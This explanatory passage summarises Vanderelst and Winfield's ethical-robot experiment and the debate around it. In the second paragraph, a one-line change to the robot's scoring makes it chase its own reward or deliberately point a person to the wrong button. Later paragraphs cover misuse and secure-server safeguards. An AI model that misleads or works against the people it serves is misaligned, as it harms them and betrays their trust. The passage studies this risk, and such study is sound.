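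About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the "human" was heading for. It then simulated five actions (doing nothing, going to either button, and pointing to either button), scored each result, and chose the action with the highest score. In the ethical version, the score measured how well the human did. If she headed for the wrong button, the assistant pointed to the right one, and otherwise it left her alone.

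Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that set the robot's score. When the robot was scored on its own result, it went for the rewarded button itself, whatever the human was doing. When it was scored on the negative of the human's result, it pointed her to the wrong button whenever she was heading for the right one. The robot's ability to predict her behaviour was the same in every version.

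This is a simple laboratory game, with a robot programmed to treat whatever the assistant pointed out as true. But the result follows from the design, since any machine that can work out what would help someone can also work out what would hurt them. A military program that recognises protected signs to spare hospitals could also help an army find hospitals to attack. A release-date calculator is harder to abuse this way because, although a vandal could make it produce wrong dates, it contains no model of what prisoners want or whom they trust. The danger therefore grows as designers widen a machine's competence, particularly if they give it a better understanding of people.

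Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots. Cave and colleagues note that machines without ethical reasoning are also vulnerable to error and corruption, so giving up on ethical robots would not remove the danger. As a technical safeguard, each robot could check its ethical rules against a secure server and be disabled if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that this would deter determined designers or hackers, and conclude that preventing misuse requires regulation and law. A server might stop a thief from reprogramming a stolen care robot, but not a manufacturer or an army that controlled the server.
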